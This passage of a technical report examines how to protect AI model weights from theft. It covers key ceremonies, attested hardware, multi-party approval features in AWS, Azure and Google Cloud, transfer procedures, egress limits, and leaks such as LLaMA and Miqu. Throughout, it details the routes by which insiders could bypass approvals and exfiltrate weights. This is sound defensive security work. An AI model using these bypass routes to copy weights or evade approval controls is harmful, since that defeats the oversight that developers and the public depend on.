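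IANA could have issued new shares, but all seven holders, including a replacement for Kaminsky, would have had to meet during a pandemic. The policy also requires the holders to prove once a year that they still have their shares. An AI developer that splits a key among its staff should require the same yearly proof, because job changes and house moves are more common than deaths and can also leave a share missing.

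Davies also questioned whether the shares would help in a disaster, since the backups are kept in the same buildings as the HSMs. A fire that destroyed all the HSMs would probably destroy the backups too, leaving the seven holders with shares of a key but no backup to use it on. In 2021 he said that IANA had never needed the shares.

### The safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a scheduled ceremony in El Segundo, one of the safes failed to open while workers were replacing a lock. The combination was right, but the bolt didn't move, and this single failure stopped every cardholder. Kühne reports in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that drilling through the lock took about 20 hours over two days, partly because it triggered anti-burglary mechanisms. IANA held the ceremony on 16 February, more than six weeks before the new signatures were due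 to take effect.

By April, the pandemic had made travel unsafe or impossible. Four of the outside volunteers, whom ICANN calls Trusted Community Representatives, transferred their credentials to IANA staff, who acted as surrogates. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* reports that different staff members received the credentials separately, that ICANN's board approved the plan, and that only seven people would be in the facility. The representatives followed remotely. IANA produced nine months of signatures instead of three so that it wouldn't need another ceremony that year. According to Pavez's *KSK Ceremony 42 Date and Plan* (2020), IANA planned to use the reduced procedure again in February 2021.

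ICANN considered drilling the deposit boxes as an alternative but was put off by February's trouble with the safe, The Register (2020) reported. Staff had drilled boxes before, for two representatives who had resigned, according to ICANN (2020). On a mailing list, Sergey Myasoedov objected that using the credentials without the representatives present would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies replied that IANA might have no choice, and that confidence shouldn't depend on the representatives alone, because the broadcasts, audits and published logs also supported it.

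Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025), if too few officers can attend and the signatures are about to expire, staff should film the event, create attestations, and drill the boxes if they can't get the keys to them. The PIN is public, so an administrator, a witness and the two safe controllers could activate the root key without any outsider if they had a drill and enough time.

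They would find it hard to do this secretly. The safe containing the HSM has seismic and other sensors, according to RIPE NCC (2020), and drilling would leave broken locks and missing or torn bags. Some of the protection against a group of insiders therefore comes from detecting what they did rather than preventing it. This is reasonable for a signing key, because ICANN can create and publish a new key if someone misuses the old one, although the switch would be disruptive, but a developer can't remedy the theft of weights by replacing them. If the developer keeps a similar emergency route to its wrapping key, forcing a box open should take longer than it takes guards to arrive.

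### Applying the ceremony to model weights

A developer could hold a ceremony to create a wrapping key, install it in a new HSM, replace a cardholder or destroy a key. These events are rare, and the room, script and division of roles would carry over with little change. A developer that doesn't want to broadcast its ceremonies could invite an outside auditor and share the footage with them.

IANA's rules for transporting keys are also worth copying. A new root key can't enter service until its encrypted backups have reached every active site. If anyone loses track of a package in transit, IANA must treat the key inside as compromised and never use it. Temporary shares must be split among couriers so that no courier can reassemble the key alone. For weights, the developer should finish this process before encrypting anything with the new key, so that if a package is suspicious, it only has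 to hold another ceremony.

Once three cards have activated the root HSM, it will sign what the attached computer sends, so the officers have to watch the screen and listen as the hash is read aloud. For weights, it would be safer for each approver to digitally sign the exact request, and for the HSM to check those signatures before unwrapping the one data key named in the request. Otherwise someone could decrypt a second model during a session the approvers had authorized only for the first.

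The comparison also has limits. The root key is a 2,048-bit RSA key with a 256-byte public modulus. A trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight is about eight billion times as large. The root key is used only for signing, which the HSM can do without revealing the key. The HSM can't run a language model, so the weights have to leave their encrypted storage and go to the AI chips.

They also have to do this much more often than IANA activates the root key, which happens about four times a year. DNSSEC handles frequent use by having the rarely used key authorize another key that Verisign uses more often. A developer can do something similar with a standing machine permission, under which the HSM automatically releases the data key to approved servers.

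But DNSSEC's delegated authority expires. Under IANA's policy, each signature from the root key is valid for at most 21 days, so a stolen zone signing key loses its official endorsement unless ICANN renews it. A developer can also make a server's permission expire so that the server can't fetch the data key again, but expiry doesn't remove weights already in the server's memory or copied to a portable drive.

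Once a server has decrypted the weights, the quorum over the key no longer protects them. Anyone with full control of an ordinary server, whether an engineer or an intruder, can usually read its memory and copy the weights or the data key without contacting the HSM again. The HSM's log would show only a routine, properly authorized load.

### Attested hardware

Confidential computing, which seals decrypted data off from the server's administrator, is meant to close this gap. Attestation connects the sealed area to the quorum. When a program starts inside the area, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a key traceable to the manufacturer. A key server, which may itself be an HSM, checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved programs. If both checks pass, the key server encrypts the data key so that only that sealed area can read it.

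The approvers can then vote on the list of programs instead of on each load. If an administrator alters the program to write the weights to a disk, its hash changes and the key server does not release the data key. The standing machine permission is therefore technically enforced, since it applies to one exact program on genuine hardware. However, every software update requires a new vote.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. If the approvers accept code with a hidden leak, the chip will still attest to it. The developer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which normally manages the keys behind the attestation.

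*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes confidential computing as now on sale but not yet easy to use. Intel, AMD, Nvidia and Amazon offer suitable hardware. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to production systems that answer users. But Gekker and colleagues still see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production. They note that manufacturers' products lack a common attestation standard, and that most of the work covers inference rather than training.

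Training matters too, because checkpoints contain the weights. A developer could seal every server that answers users and still leave a nearly finished model in the ordinary memory of its training cluster, where the people with the most access work.

Even the most advanced of these systems depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. According to Gekker and colleagues, designers did not build these systems to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. The systems should be more useful against a curious administrator or an ordinary intruder than against an intelligence agency that can take a server apart.

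### Secure weight modules

The secure weight module, essentially the HSM for an entire model that RAND proposed in 2024, would go further. Gekker and colleagues describe a chip with no operating system or general-purpose instructions. One section of memory would hold the weights, and another would hold inputs, intermediate values and outputs. Fixed pathways between them would let the chip calculate with the weights but not copy them out. An independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip attempted an invalid operation.

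With such a module, a quorum would still decide which devices receive the weights and which firmware they run. A corrupt quorum could send the weights to a fake module, so attestation would remain essential.

The module doesn't exist yet, and Gekker and colleagues expect a complete version to be several years from production. Leading firms estimate that the tamper resistance alone would take between 18 months and four years to develop if it had to withstand states. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a performance loss of less than 10 percent, which seems ambitious for hardware that also has to detect drills and electromagnetic probes. Engineers would need new ways to diagnose faults because they could no longer look inside, and firmware updates would need careful design to avoid creating an opening for attackers.

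The module's answers could also leak information. Decades of research have established what a conventional HSM can safely output, but there is no comparable research for language models. An attacker could collect enough answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation, without access to the weights. Possible defenses include returning less detail about each word's probability, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. Some of these would make the model less useful to honest customers.

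## Setting up multi-party approval in commercial clouds

Many AI developers rent storage and chips from a cloud provider and keep their weights in a bucket, an online storage folder whose access rules the customer sets. In an ordinary cloud account, one administrator with enough permissions can copy a bucket to another account or delete it. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud all offer approval features, but most of these protect things other than buckets, such as backups or login settings.

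### AWS Multi-party approval

AWS (2025) launched Multi-party approval on 17 June 2025 to help customers recover their backups. AWS gave the example of an attacker who gains root access, the most powerful login to an AWS account. The customer's backups are still safe in a logically air-gapped vault, an isolated store whose contents nobody can alter, but the customer can reach them only through AWS's support staff. With Multi-party approval, a group of trusted people can open the vault from a different account.

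The process has six steps:

1. An administrator creates an approval team. AWS's *Create an approval team* sets a minimum of three approvers and two approvals, and AWS allows up to 20 approvers.
2. Every approver must accept an emailed invitation within 24 hours. If anyone declines, the team is inactive.
3. The administrator shares the team with the account that owns the vault and with a recovery account. A vault administrator then assigns the team to the vault.
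4. When the company needs the backups, a requester in the recovery account asks to create a restore access vault, which gives read-only access to them. AWS checks that she has the ordinary permissions and opens an approval session.
5. The approvers receive an email, log in to a portal and vote. They can see who made the request, the operation, the account and region, and the requester's comments.
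6. As soon as enough approvers agree, AWS runs the operation with the requester's permissions, if she still has them. Under AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval*, a session expires after 24 hours, and silence counts as a rejection.

The operation runs immediately after the last required approval, so nobody has time to veto it. According to AWS's *How Multi-party approval works*, approvers are not emailed the result, but they can look it up in the portal.

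Once a team is active, any change to its members or threshold needs the team's approval, so its administrator can't replace the approvers alone. But AWS requires no approval the first time someone assigns a team to a vault, so an administrator could assign a team of accomplices to a new vault. AWS suggests preventing this with a service control policy, a rule that limits what accounts across an organization can do. The sample policy blocks the assignment of any team except one that the customer names.

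AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* recommends managing the approval team in a second AWS organization. An organization is a group of accounts under one management account. If the approvers' logins belonged to the same organization as the vault, an attacker who took over its management account might control those logins too. AWS also recommends using a different vendor's identity provider for the second organization. Customers should share the team in advance, because they may not be able to during an attack.

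Even in a separate organization, an administrator who manages the approvers' logins could reset an approver's credentials and vote in that person's name. In February 2026 AWS (2026) began requiring a six-digit code for each vote, emailed to the approver's registered address. The code works for ten minutes and allows three attempts. In May AWS (2026) extended the check to logically air-gapped vaults. The check works only if the administrator can't read the approver's email or change the registered address. An administrator may be able to do either if the same people run the company's email and its cloud logins.

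AWS has also added test votes, which administrators can run to find approvers who have left or stopped responding (*Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining*, 2026).

At the end of May 2026, AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* listed seven protected operations:

- creating a restore access vault;
- revoking access to one;
- assigning an approval team to a backup vault, after the first time;
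- removing the team from the vault;
- importing a root certificate into AWS Payment Cryptography, a service that manages keys for card payments;
- assigning an approval team to that service;
- removing the team from it.

AWS (2026) had added the payment service a month earlier. The list does not include reading, copying, deleting or decrypting objects in a bucket, so an administrator with the right permissions could copy a bucket of weights without starting an approval session.

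Even backups can be read without a vote by the approval team, because the setup that AWS recommends also lets authorized users in another account read the vault through ordinary sharing.

The feature also creates a new export route for a developer that backs up its weights this way. The recovery account can copy whatever is in the restore vault, and the people who run the original account can't stop it. AWS's minimum quorum of 2-of-3 would be weaker than the 3-of-7 in the sample table for copying weights outside approved sites. The developer should require the same quorum from the recovery team as it does for any other export.

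### Quorums on rented HSMs

Google Cloud rents out dedicated HSM space that a quorum of the customer's administrators controls. In the example in Google Cloud's *Single-tenant Cloud HSM overview*, three of five administrators must approve each maintenance operation. They create their private control keys outside Google Cloud and should keep them on physical tokens. One administrator proposes an operation, the required number sign it with their keys, and someone then runs it. The proposal expires after 24 hours if nobody has run it. Every member of the quorum must sign to register the control keys, according to Google Cloud's *Create and manage a Single-tenant Cloud HSM instance*.

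Requiring signatures is stronger than emailing a code, because an administrator who resets someone's password still can't produce that person's signature. But the quorum covers only managing the HSM. Once the HSM is running, developers can create and use keys in it without quorum approval, so an engineer with permission to decrypt the weights can still do so alone.

The quorum does more to prevent loss. Deleting the HSM permanently destroys every key created in it, and one administrator can't do that alone. But deleting the cloud project that contains the HSM also makes the keys unrecoverable, so Google recommends a lien, a setting that blocks deletion of the project.

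The quorum also has to refresh the HSM at least every 120 days, or the HSM shuts off and its keys stop working. If the model's inference servers depend on one of those keys, a missed refresh would eventually stop them from loading the weights. Shutting off the HSM on purpose also takes a quorum, so the person on duty needs a quicker way to cut off access during a theft.

AWS also rents out HSMs, under the name CloudHSM, and supports quorum authentication for administering them. Before relying on quorum authentication to protect weights, a developer should test whether one person can still use the key that unwraps them.

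### Microsoft Azure

Azure's multi-user authorization protects backups from a single administrator acting alone. Without it, the administrator of a backup vault can stop a backup and delete its data immediately, according to Microsoft's *Configure Multi-User Authorization and RBAC for backup*.

With multi-user authorization, a backup administrator runs the vault, and a security administrator owns a separate object called a Resource Guard. To perform a protected operation, the backup administrator requests a temporary role on the guard, which the security administrator grants and then removes after the operation. Microsoft's *About Multi-user authorization using Resource Guard* warns that the backup administrator must not have standing permission to use or change the guard. Protection is strongest when the guard is in a different tenant, which has its own directory of users and administrators.

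The guard always covers turning off the vault's security features and removing the guard itself. Customers can choose whether it also covers other operations, such as deleting backups, shortening how long the vault keeps them, and turning off the setting that makes them unalterable. Restoring a backup isn't on the list of operations the guard can cover, though a Microsoft best-practices guide says multi-user authorization covers restores. A developer should test whether it does, because restoring a backup of the weights creates another copy.

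Each approval covers a period of access rather than one specified operation, so while the backup administrator has the temporary role, he can perform other operations that the guard protects. The guard covers only backups in the vault, so anyone with the right permissions can still copy or delete the original weights.

Privileged Identity Management (PIM), another Azure feature, can control access to the original weights. An engineer is eligible for a role, such as one that can read a storage container, but has no access until she activates the role. The company can require approval for each activation, which lasts between 1 and 24 hours. The approvers don't need access to the weights.

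PIM cannot require more than one approval. Microsoft's *Approve or deny requests for Azure resource roles in Privileged Identity Management* states that the first approver to respond decides the request, so naming five approvers creates a 1-of-5 quorum. Adding approvers makes it easier to get a quick answer, but it also raises the chance that at least one of them is compromised. If each approver has the illustrative 1 percent chance of being compromised, that chance is 4.9 percent with five approvers.

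According to Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management*, anyone with the Owner or User Access Administrator role can change the approval settings. One such administrator could remove the approval requirement from the role that grants read access to the weights. The developer would have to require approval for those two roles too, and make sure nobody held them permanently.

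### Google Cloud

Google's *Multi-party approval for sensitive actions* requires a second administrator to approve sensitive changes to settings in the Admin console, where a company manages its Google accounts. It doesn't cover cloud storage. According to Google (2025), the feature is off by default and needs at least two super administrators, the most powerful users of the console. A super administrator can also turn it off. The feature is still worth using if the people who approve weight exports log in with Google accounts, because it makes their security settings harder for one person to weaken.

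Privileged Access Manager is much closer to what a developer needs. It gives people roles temporarily, and a condition can restrict a role to particular resources, such as one bucket. It allows two successive levels of approval, with up to five approvals at each, according to Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview*. The sample 3-of-7 quorum would fit if the company required approval from two engineers at the first level and an executive at the second.

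The company can also add automated services and AI agents as approvers, or create emergency access that needs no approval. Either could undermine the rule. For example, an on-call engineer with emergency access to the role that can read the weights could skip the three approvals.

Privileged Access Manager adds the requested role to the project's access policy and removes it later. An administrator who can edit that policy directly can add the same role without approval. The feature therefore enforces approval only if nobody has standing permission to read the weights or to change who can read them.

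Access Approval governs access by Google's employees, not the customer's. When a support technician or engineer at Google needs the customer's data, an administrator at the customer must approve the request. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, some types of access are exempt, and Google can approve requests automatically during urgent outages, though it logs them. A customer that wants stricter control can require approvals signed with its own key. The wider dispute over how far to trust a cloud provider's staff matters most when weights move to another company's site.

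In the table's staff column, "Not covered" means that the feature does not restrict the provider's employees, though other controls may.

| Feature | Operations covered | Approvals | Who can switch it off or bypass it | Provider's staff | Can it stop one administrator from copying or deleting a bucket? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Multi-party approval | Opening restore vaults; importing payment certificates; team changes | At least 2, from a team of 3 to 20 | The approval team, once it is in place | Not covered; AWS support can restore access to an account | No |
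| Azure Resource Guard | Deleting or weakening backups | 1 security administrator | The guard's owner | Not covered | No, but it protects backups from deletion |
| Azure PIM | Activating a role | 1; the first response decides | An Owner or User Access Administrator | Not covered | Yes, if nobody has standing access or can change the settings alone |
| Google multi-party approval | Admin console settings | 1 other administrator | A super administrator | Not covered | No |
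| Google Privileged Access Manager | Temporary roles | Up to 5 at each of 2 levels | Its administrator, or anyone who can edit the access policy | Not covered | Yes, if nobody has standing access or can change the policy alone |
| Google Access Approval | Google staff's access to customer data | 1 customer administrator | The customer's administrators | Exempt access and automatic approval in outages | No |
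| Google Single-tenant Cloud HSM | Managing the HSM | Set by the customer, such as 3-of-5 | The quorum; deleting the project also destroys the keys | No access while the HSM is off | No, but it protects keys from deletion |

### Building an approval for the bucket

To protect the bucket itself, a developer has to set the permissions so that no one can get access without approval. Google Cloud's *Protect project liens by using Privileged Access Manager* shows how to do this for the permission to remove a lien. The customer takes that permission away from everyone, creates a role that contains only that permission, and lets people use the role for an hour at a time after someone approves.

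A similar design for weights would have six steps:

1. The developer puts the weights in an account or project of their own and removes everyone's standing permission to read, copy, snapshot, decrypt or delete them. Only approved machines can still read them.
2. An organization-wide policy denies those operations to every identity except the approved machines and a special export role. An administrator of the account then can't get access by changing its local settings.
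3. Only an approval service can give out the export role. The requester sends it the files, destination, purpose, duration and access list.
4. The service calculates the files' hashes and shows the approvers the full request. Each approver signs it with a hardware key.
5. The service checks that it has enough valid signatures and that none came from the requester.
6. It issues a short-lived credential, a temporary digital pass that can read only the listed files and expires when the approved time is up.

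Deletion needs a separate role, so that approval to read the files never includes permission to delete them. Locks and waiting periods can protect against a mistaken approval.

On Google Cloud, Privileged Access Manager can collect the approvals and grant the temporary role, but it doesn't calculate hashes or check the destination. On Azure, PIM can grant the temporary role, but a developer that wants two approvals needs its own service to collect them. AWS's Multi-party approval doesn't cover the bucket, so the developer has to build or buy the approval service.

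Someone can still misuse a credential before it expires. At 10 gigabits per second, copying a two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes, so an engineer with an hour of access could send one copy to the approved destination and another to herself. The service should therefore give the credential to a transfer program that can write only to the approved destination, and should never show the credential to the engineer.

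The service also needs protection from tampering. Google Cloud publishes an open-source tool that puts each request into a signed token, which records the requester, the reviewers, the role, the resource and the start and end times. A requester can't change the resource after review, because the signature would no longer match. But the tool signs the tokens through a single service account, an identity that belongs to software, so anyone who controlled that account could forge a request. In the design above, the approvers sign with their own keys, so the service can't forge their approvals. It could still issue a credential without any approvals, unless an HSM checks the signatures itself before unwrapping the data key.

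The approvers shouldn't be able to change the rules alone either. Under AWS's scheme, a quorum of the approval team can replace its members or lower its own threshold, though never below two. If a developer's own service worked this way and required three approvals for an export, those three approvers could lower the requirement to two for every later export. It is safer to keep the service's code, approver list and organization-wide policy in a second organization with its own administrators. These administrators can propose changes but not approve them, and approvers can't install the changes they approve. Each change would also need the larger quorum and 24-hour delay in the sample table.

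The approved machines need the same care. In most clouds, an engineer can start a new virtual machine and assign it an existing machine role. If she assigns the role that loads weights for inference, she can log in to the new machine and read the weights without approval. Anyone who can assign that role, or log in to a machine that has it, can therefore read the weights.

### Remaining single points of control

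Someone who controls the root login or the management account can undo much of this design. AWS's service control policies don't restrict the management account, so the weights should never be stored there, and nobody should use that account for daily work. Someone with full control of it could also remove the policy that denies access to the weights. One person can keep the root password and another the hardware key for logging in, but the developer also has to protect the recovery process. If the provider will reset the root login for anyone who can read one mailbox and answer one phone, one person could get in without the password or the key.

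The identity provider determines who counts as an approver. An administrator who can reset logins might be able to vote as several approvers and meet a 3-of-7 quorum alone. On Azure, administrators who manage Conditional Access, the rules for when and how people may log in, can weaken the checks on someone activating a role. Microsoft advises customers to treat these administrators as highly privileged. Hardware keys help if the approval service keeps its own list of them. If the identity provider keeps the list, its administrator can add a key for himself.

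Deployment pipelines, the automated systems that install new software and settings, are easier to overlook, and they often have more permissions than any employee. Many companies use Terraform, a tool that configures cloud accounts from text files. Google Cloud warns that some Terraform settings can overwrite the temporary roles that Privileged Access Manager has added. A tool that can do this could also add a permanent role. If one engineer can change the text file and run the pipeline, she can give herself access to the weights, and the change may look like routine maintenance. The two-person rule for sensitive code therefore has to cover the pipeline's files, its settings and the machines it runs on.

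A failure in one place can also block approvals. AWS hosts all approval teams in its Northern Virginia region, including those that protect vaults elsewhere. An outage there could prevent a team from opening a vault when the company needed its backups.

To test the setup, a developer can put a dummy file in a bucket with the same rules as the real one. Each administrator, acting alone, then tries to copy and delete it using every permission they have, including the power to change permissions. The developer should repeat the test after any major change to its accounts, because one new role or pipeline can again let one person bypass approval.

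## Approving a copy and moving weights between sites

A cloud's permissions apply only within that cloud, so once a developer has copied weights to a second cloud, the first cloud's administrators can't restrict or delete the new copy. The approvers therefore have to settle all the important conditions before the transfer.

### One transfer from start to finish

No standard prescribes the exact steps in this example transfer. A developer has trained a model with a trillion weights in one cloud and wants to serve customers from another. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 2 TB, which the developer stores as 400 encrypted files of 5 GB each.

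An engineer submits a request specifying the files, destination, purpose, duration and access list. She can't move anything yet, but she can lie about the purpose or ask for more than the job needs, such as a full training checkpoint when the new servers need only the weights.

The approval service reads the files inside the protected environment and produces a manifest listing each file's size and hash. It then hashes the manifest, so the approvers can sign one short value that covers all 400 files. Someone who controls only the model registry could relabel the flagship model as a small test model. Anyone who checked the file sizes would notice, because a test model with 20 billion weights should take up 40 GB.

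Next, the destination has to prove that it is secure. The receiving machine creates a pair of keys inside protected hardware. Anyone can encrypt data with the public key, but the private key needed to decrypt it never leaves that hardware. The machine also sends an attestation of its hardware and software. Thiergart and colleagues require the AI chips in an SL5 enclave to support attestation, so that a sender can check a chip before trusting it with sensitive data.

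The attestation must include the public key, so that an attacker can't forward a genuine machine's statement with his own key. It must include a random number that the sender has just chosen, so that an attacker can't replay an old statement. The approvers also need a recent audit of the site, because an attestation doesn't cover the building or its staff. A dishonest technician could wait until the machine passes attestation and then open the case. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models for AI chips exclude physical attacks.

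Both sides then approve the transfer. The second cloud is a new site, so the sender needs the 3-of-7 quorum from the sample table. Each approver signs the manifest's hash, the destination's public key and the expiry time together. At the destination, two people confirm that they are expecting the model and accept responsibility for it. Each also reads out the public key's hash on a video call, so that neither can substitute a different key alone. A single dishonest approver can't send the weights, but can stall the request or tell an accomplice when the weights will be in transit.

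The service now gives the transfer program a short-lived credential, and the network team lifts the egress limit for this one transfer. Anyone who could change the program without review could make it send a second copy elsewhere. Every change therefore needs two reviewers, and the program should run on an attested machine that nobody can log in to.

On that machine, the program decrypts the files and encrypts them again with a one-time data key, which it wraps with the destination's public key. A network engineer who records the whole transfer gets 2 TB of unreadable data. He could keep it and hope to steal the key later, so both sides destroy the one-time key after the files arrive. (The developer could avoid decrypting anything by sending the stored files and their existing key. But both copies would then share a key, and the recording would stay readable to anyone who stole it from either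 site.)

The receiving machine decrypts each file, hashes it and compares the result with the manifest. An operator at the receiving site could falsely report a failure and ask for the model again, which would reopen the transfer route. To prevent this, the machine should sign a list of the hashes it computed, and any repeat transfer should need new approval.

Transfers leave temporary copies behind, such as half-finished uploads or nightly backups of a staging folder. Destroying the one-time key makes the encrypted copies unreadable, but staff have to find and delete any decrypted ones. The person who deletes them could keep a copy and record it as deleted. A colleague should therefore check the storage inventory, although this will only reveal copies on systems the company knows about.

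The credential expires by itself, but temporary accounts and network rules may not. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) calls the general problem "access persistence" and recommends automatic expiry, checklists for ending access and searches for dormant accounts. An administrator who set up the temporary accounts could keep an extra one for himself, so someone else should compare the account lists from before and after the transfer.

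Finally, someone who took no part in the transfer reconciles the logs. The approval system should show one transfer, and the key log should show one wrapped key. The transfer program should have read 400 files, and the destination should have received 400. Packet headers add roughly 3 percent to a 2 TB transfer, so the network counters should show about 2.06 TB. A reading of 4 TB would mean something else went out too, and a reviewer who tolerates an unexplained 3 percent would miss a stolen 60 GB model. If different administrators run these systems, one person can't falsify all the logs to match.

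### Egress limits

Egress limits protect weights because the files are so large. Sending $S$ bytes at $r$ bits per second takes $8S/r$ seconds.

| Rate | 2 TB model | Same model at four bits per weight (0.5 TB) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |

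The limit on outgoing data has to be low enough that stealing the model takes longer than the company needs to notice and stop the theft. If the company needs a week, a limit of 10 megabits a second is low enough to protect the full model but not the compressed one, and a thief inside the environment may be able to compress the model first. The limit also has to apply to all exits combined, because ten exits at 10 megabits a second each would let the full model out in under two days.

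A cap on outgoing data also limits the model's useful output. For this model, RAND's suggested cap of 1 percent of the weights' size per year comes to about 5 kilobits, or roughly 100 words of text, per second. That might be enough for a research cluster, but not for a popular chatbot.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware-enforced limit works only if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and they have not yet proposed a figure. To save bandwidth, they suggest keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before sending them out. The model could also send out only high-level plans for experiments, for less capable models outside to carry out.

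Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's limits on data leaving its systems as "preliminary" and experimental. To build them, the company had to work out how data was leaving, which also helped it detect attacks. Anthropic expects the limits eventually to be low enough that stealing weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who has broken deep into its systems. It also says it may one day have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection. The accompanying announcement says security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft.

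The company published no rate, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. It also listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls as unfinished work, which matters because a single exception can make a limit irrelevant.

The transfer in the worked example needs an exception to the bandwidth limit. At 10 megabits a second it would take 18.5 days, and meanwhile the monitoring staff would have to ignore the kind of traffic they are supposed to catch. Raising the limit to 10 gigabits a second for an hour would let out 4.5 TB, enough for two full copies. An engineer who already had decrypted weights from an inference server could wait for that hour and send them out too. The exception should therefore cover only traffic from the one sending machine to the one destination, and close after 2.1 TB.

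Changing the egress limit also needs its own quorum, because the limit is meant to protect the weights when the export quorum has failed. If approval of an export automatically lifted the limit, three corrupt approvers would defeat both protections. Under the sample table, changing an egress limit takes another 3-of-7 quorum and a 24-hour delay. These approvers should come from a different group, such as network operations, and use a separate approval system. They only have to check whether the approved volume and destination match the manifest and whether any other exception overlaps, not whether the export is a good idea.

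The transfer now involves nine people, including the requester and the two people at the destination, which is the same number as a root key ceremony. A company could manage a transfer like this a few times a year.

### Encrypted drives between SL5 sites

The SL5 draft doesn't allow such an exception. Thiergart and colleagues require each Weight Enclave to be in a single building and forbid direct network connections between enclaves. Any transfer above the egress limit must travel on encrypted physical media. They aren't sure that anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

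Carrying an occasional copy on a drive is little trouble. A 2 TB drive that spends five hours on the road delivers an average of 0.9 gigabits a second. The developer can send the key separately and have two custodians travel with the drive. One dishonest custodian could still lose or destroy the drive, so the sender should keep the original until the destination has checked the hashes.

The rule is a much greater obstacle to training that spans several sites. In conventional training, groups of chips repeatedly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust each weight. For a trillion-weight model, one uncompressed exchange at two bytes per weight is another 2 TB, and a training run may need many thousands of exchanges, too many for a courier who comes once a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible under their rule, or may need very different methods.

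They offer one speculative example, reinforcement learning in which the sites synchronize once a day by physical media. The model learns from its scores on tasks it attempts, so each site could train separately for a day. The copies at different sites would diverge, and it is unclear how much this would harm the model. They ask for better ideas and for evidence on whether network links could be made safe after all. A developer planning new data centers has to guess whether they can, because if not, it may need to fit a whole training run into one building.

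### The cloud provider's own staff

The access list for the example transfer should include the second cloud's technicians and administrators, even though they have no vote on approvals. People have publicly disputed whether Anthropic's security standard covers such staff.

In version 2.2 of its policy, which applied at the time, Anthropic promised that ASL-3 models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". According to the text Anthropic reproduced, the promise covered attacks by corporate espionage teams and internal employees but not by "sophisticated" insiders. The policy defined these as insiders who have standing access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Because this definition depends on access rather than skill, the exemption includes the people who make requests under Anthropic's two-party control.

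In November 2025, when Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host its Claude models, an outside critic argued that the company was breaking its promise to protect against corporate espionage teams, because the promise made no exception for those of its own hosts. Amazon and Google already offered Claude in many regions, which suggested that the weights were in ordinary data centers. An executive at one of these providers could send a corporate espionage team to the machines and have the access logs altered. The critic thought a competent team with unlimited physical access could extract the weights without much difficulty, but estimated only about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

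Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud, without exceptions, but that he could not discuss particular partners. According to the critic, he later said that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the issue.

Another Anthropic employee also said the scenario was out of scope, because "insider" can cover people at partner companies who have authorized access. The critic answered that data center executives can reach the machines without any authority over the weights. The employee then said he had read the exclusion as covering only people with authorized access to the weights themselves, and did not know why the policy used broader wording. He thought partners' staff who had only physical access were in scope. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he did not know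 all the details. He said he would push for clearer wording.

After that concession, the dispute was about whether those staff can get the weights, rather than about wording. If they are in scope and can get them, Anthropic broke its promise, but neither side produced evidence that settles this. Another participant pointed out that Amazon designed its Nitro servers so that its own staff can't access customers' data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed the design. The critic replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, which supports the critic's doubt but doesn't show that a team could carry out such an attack unnoticed in a working data center.

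Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, multi-party code review and approval of access for model deployments. Anthropic hasn't published test results for any partner. The number of people the exemption covers is also unsettled. The critic had assumed 50 to 100 and estimated that the broader reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000. The employee doubted that thousands of people at partners had authorized access.

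Other developers can avoid this argument by stating in their policies which organizations' staff count as insiders. People approving a transfer can also ask the provider what would stop a technician who has an executive's permission.

### Leaks after handover

Once a recipient can decrypt the files, the sender's approvers can't affect what happens to them. In February 2023 Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights. Soon afterwards someone published the full model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file can pass it on. Hurel and colleagues class this as accidental exposure and blame human and technical errors and inadequate protection. That seems to understate the uploader's role, since whoever published the files apparently meant to leak them, even though Meta didn't.

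Approving recipients one at a time hides how the risk adds up. If each recipient independently has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the weights (an illustrative figure), the chance of at least one leak among 1,000 recipients is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 percent. Approvers should therefore see how many other people already hold a copy.

The French company Mistral had a similar leak in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model under the name "miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. It was an older model, compressed and watermarked. A watermark is a hidden mark that may help trace a leaked copy to its recipient. It can deter people who know it is there, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the copy.

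The customer may have been honest when it received the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend contracts that require recipients to destroy the data afterwards, so that the developer can sue a recipient that doesn't. A quorum could have prevented either leak only by refusing to hand over the weights.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators who test a model for dangerous capabilities have some of the best reasons to want deep access. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, including to internal components where appropriate. Developers rarely have to export the weights to provide this access.

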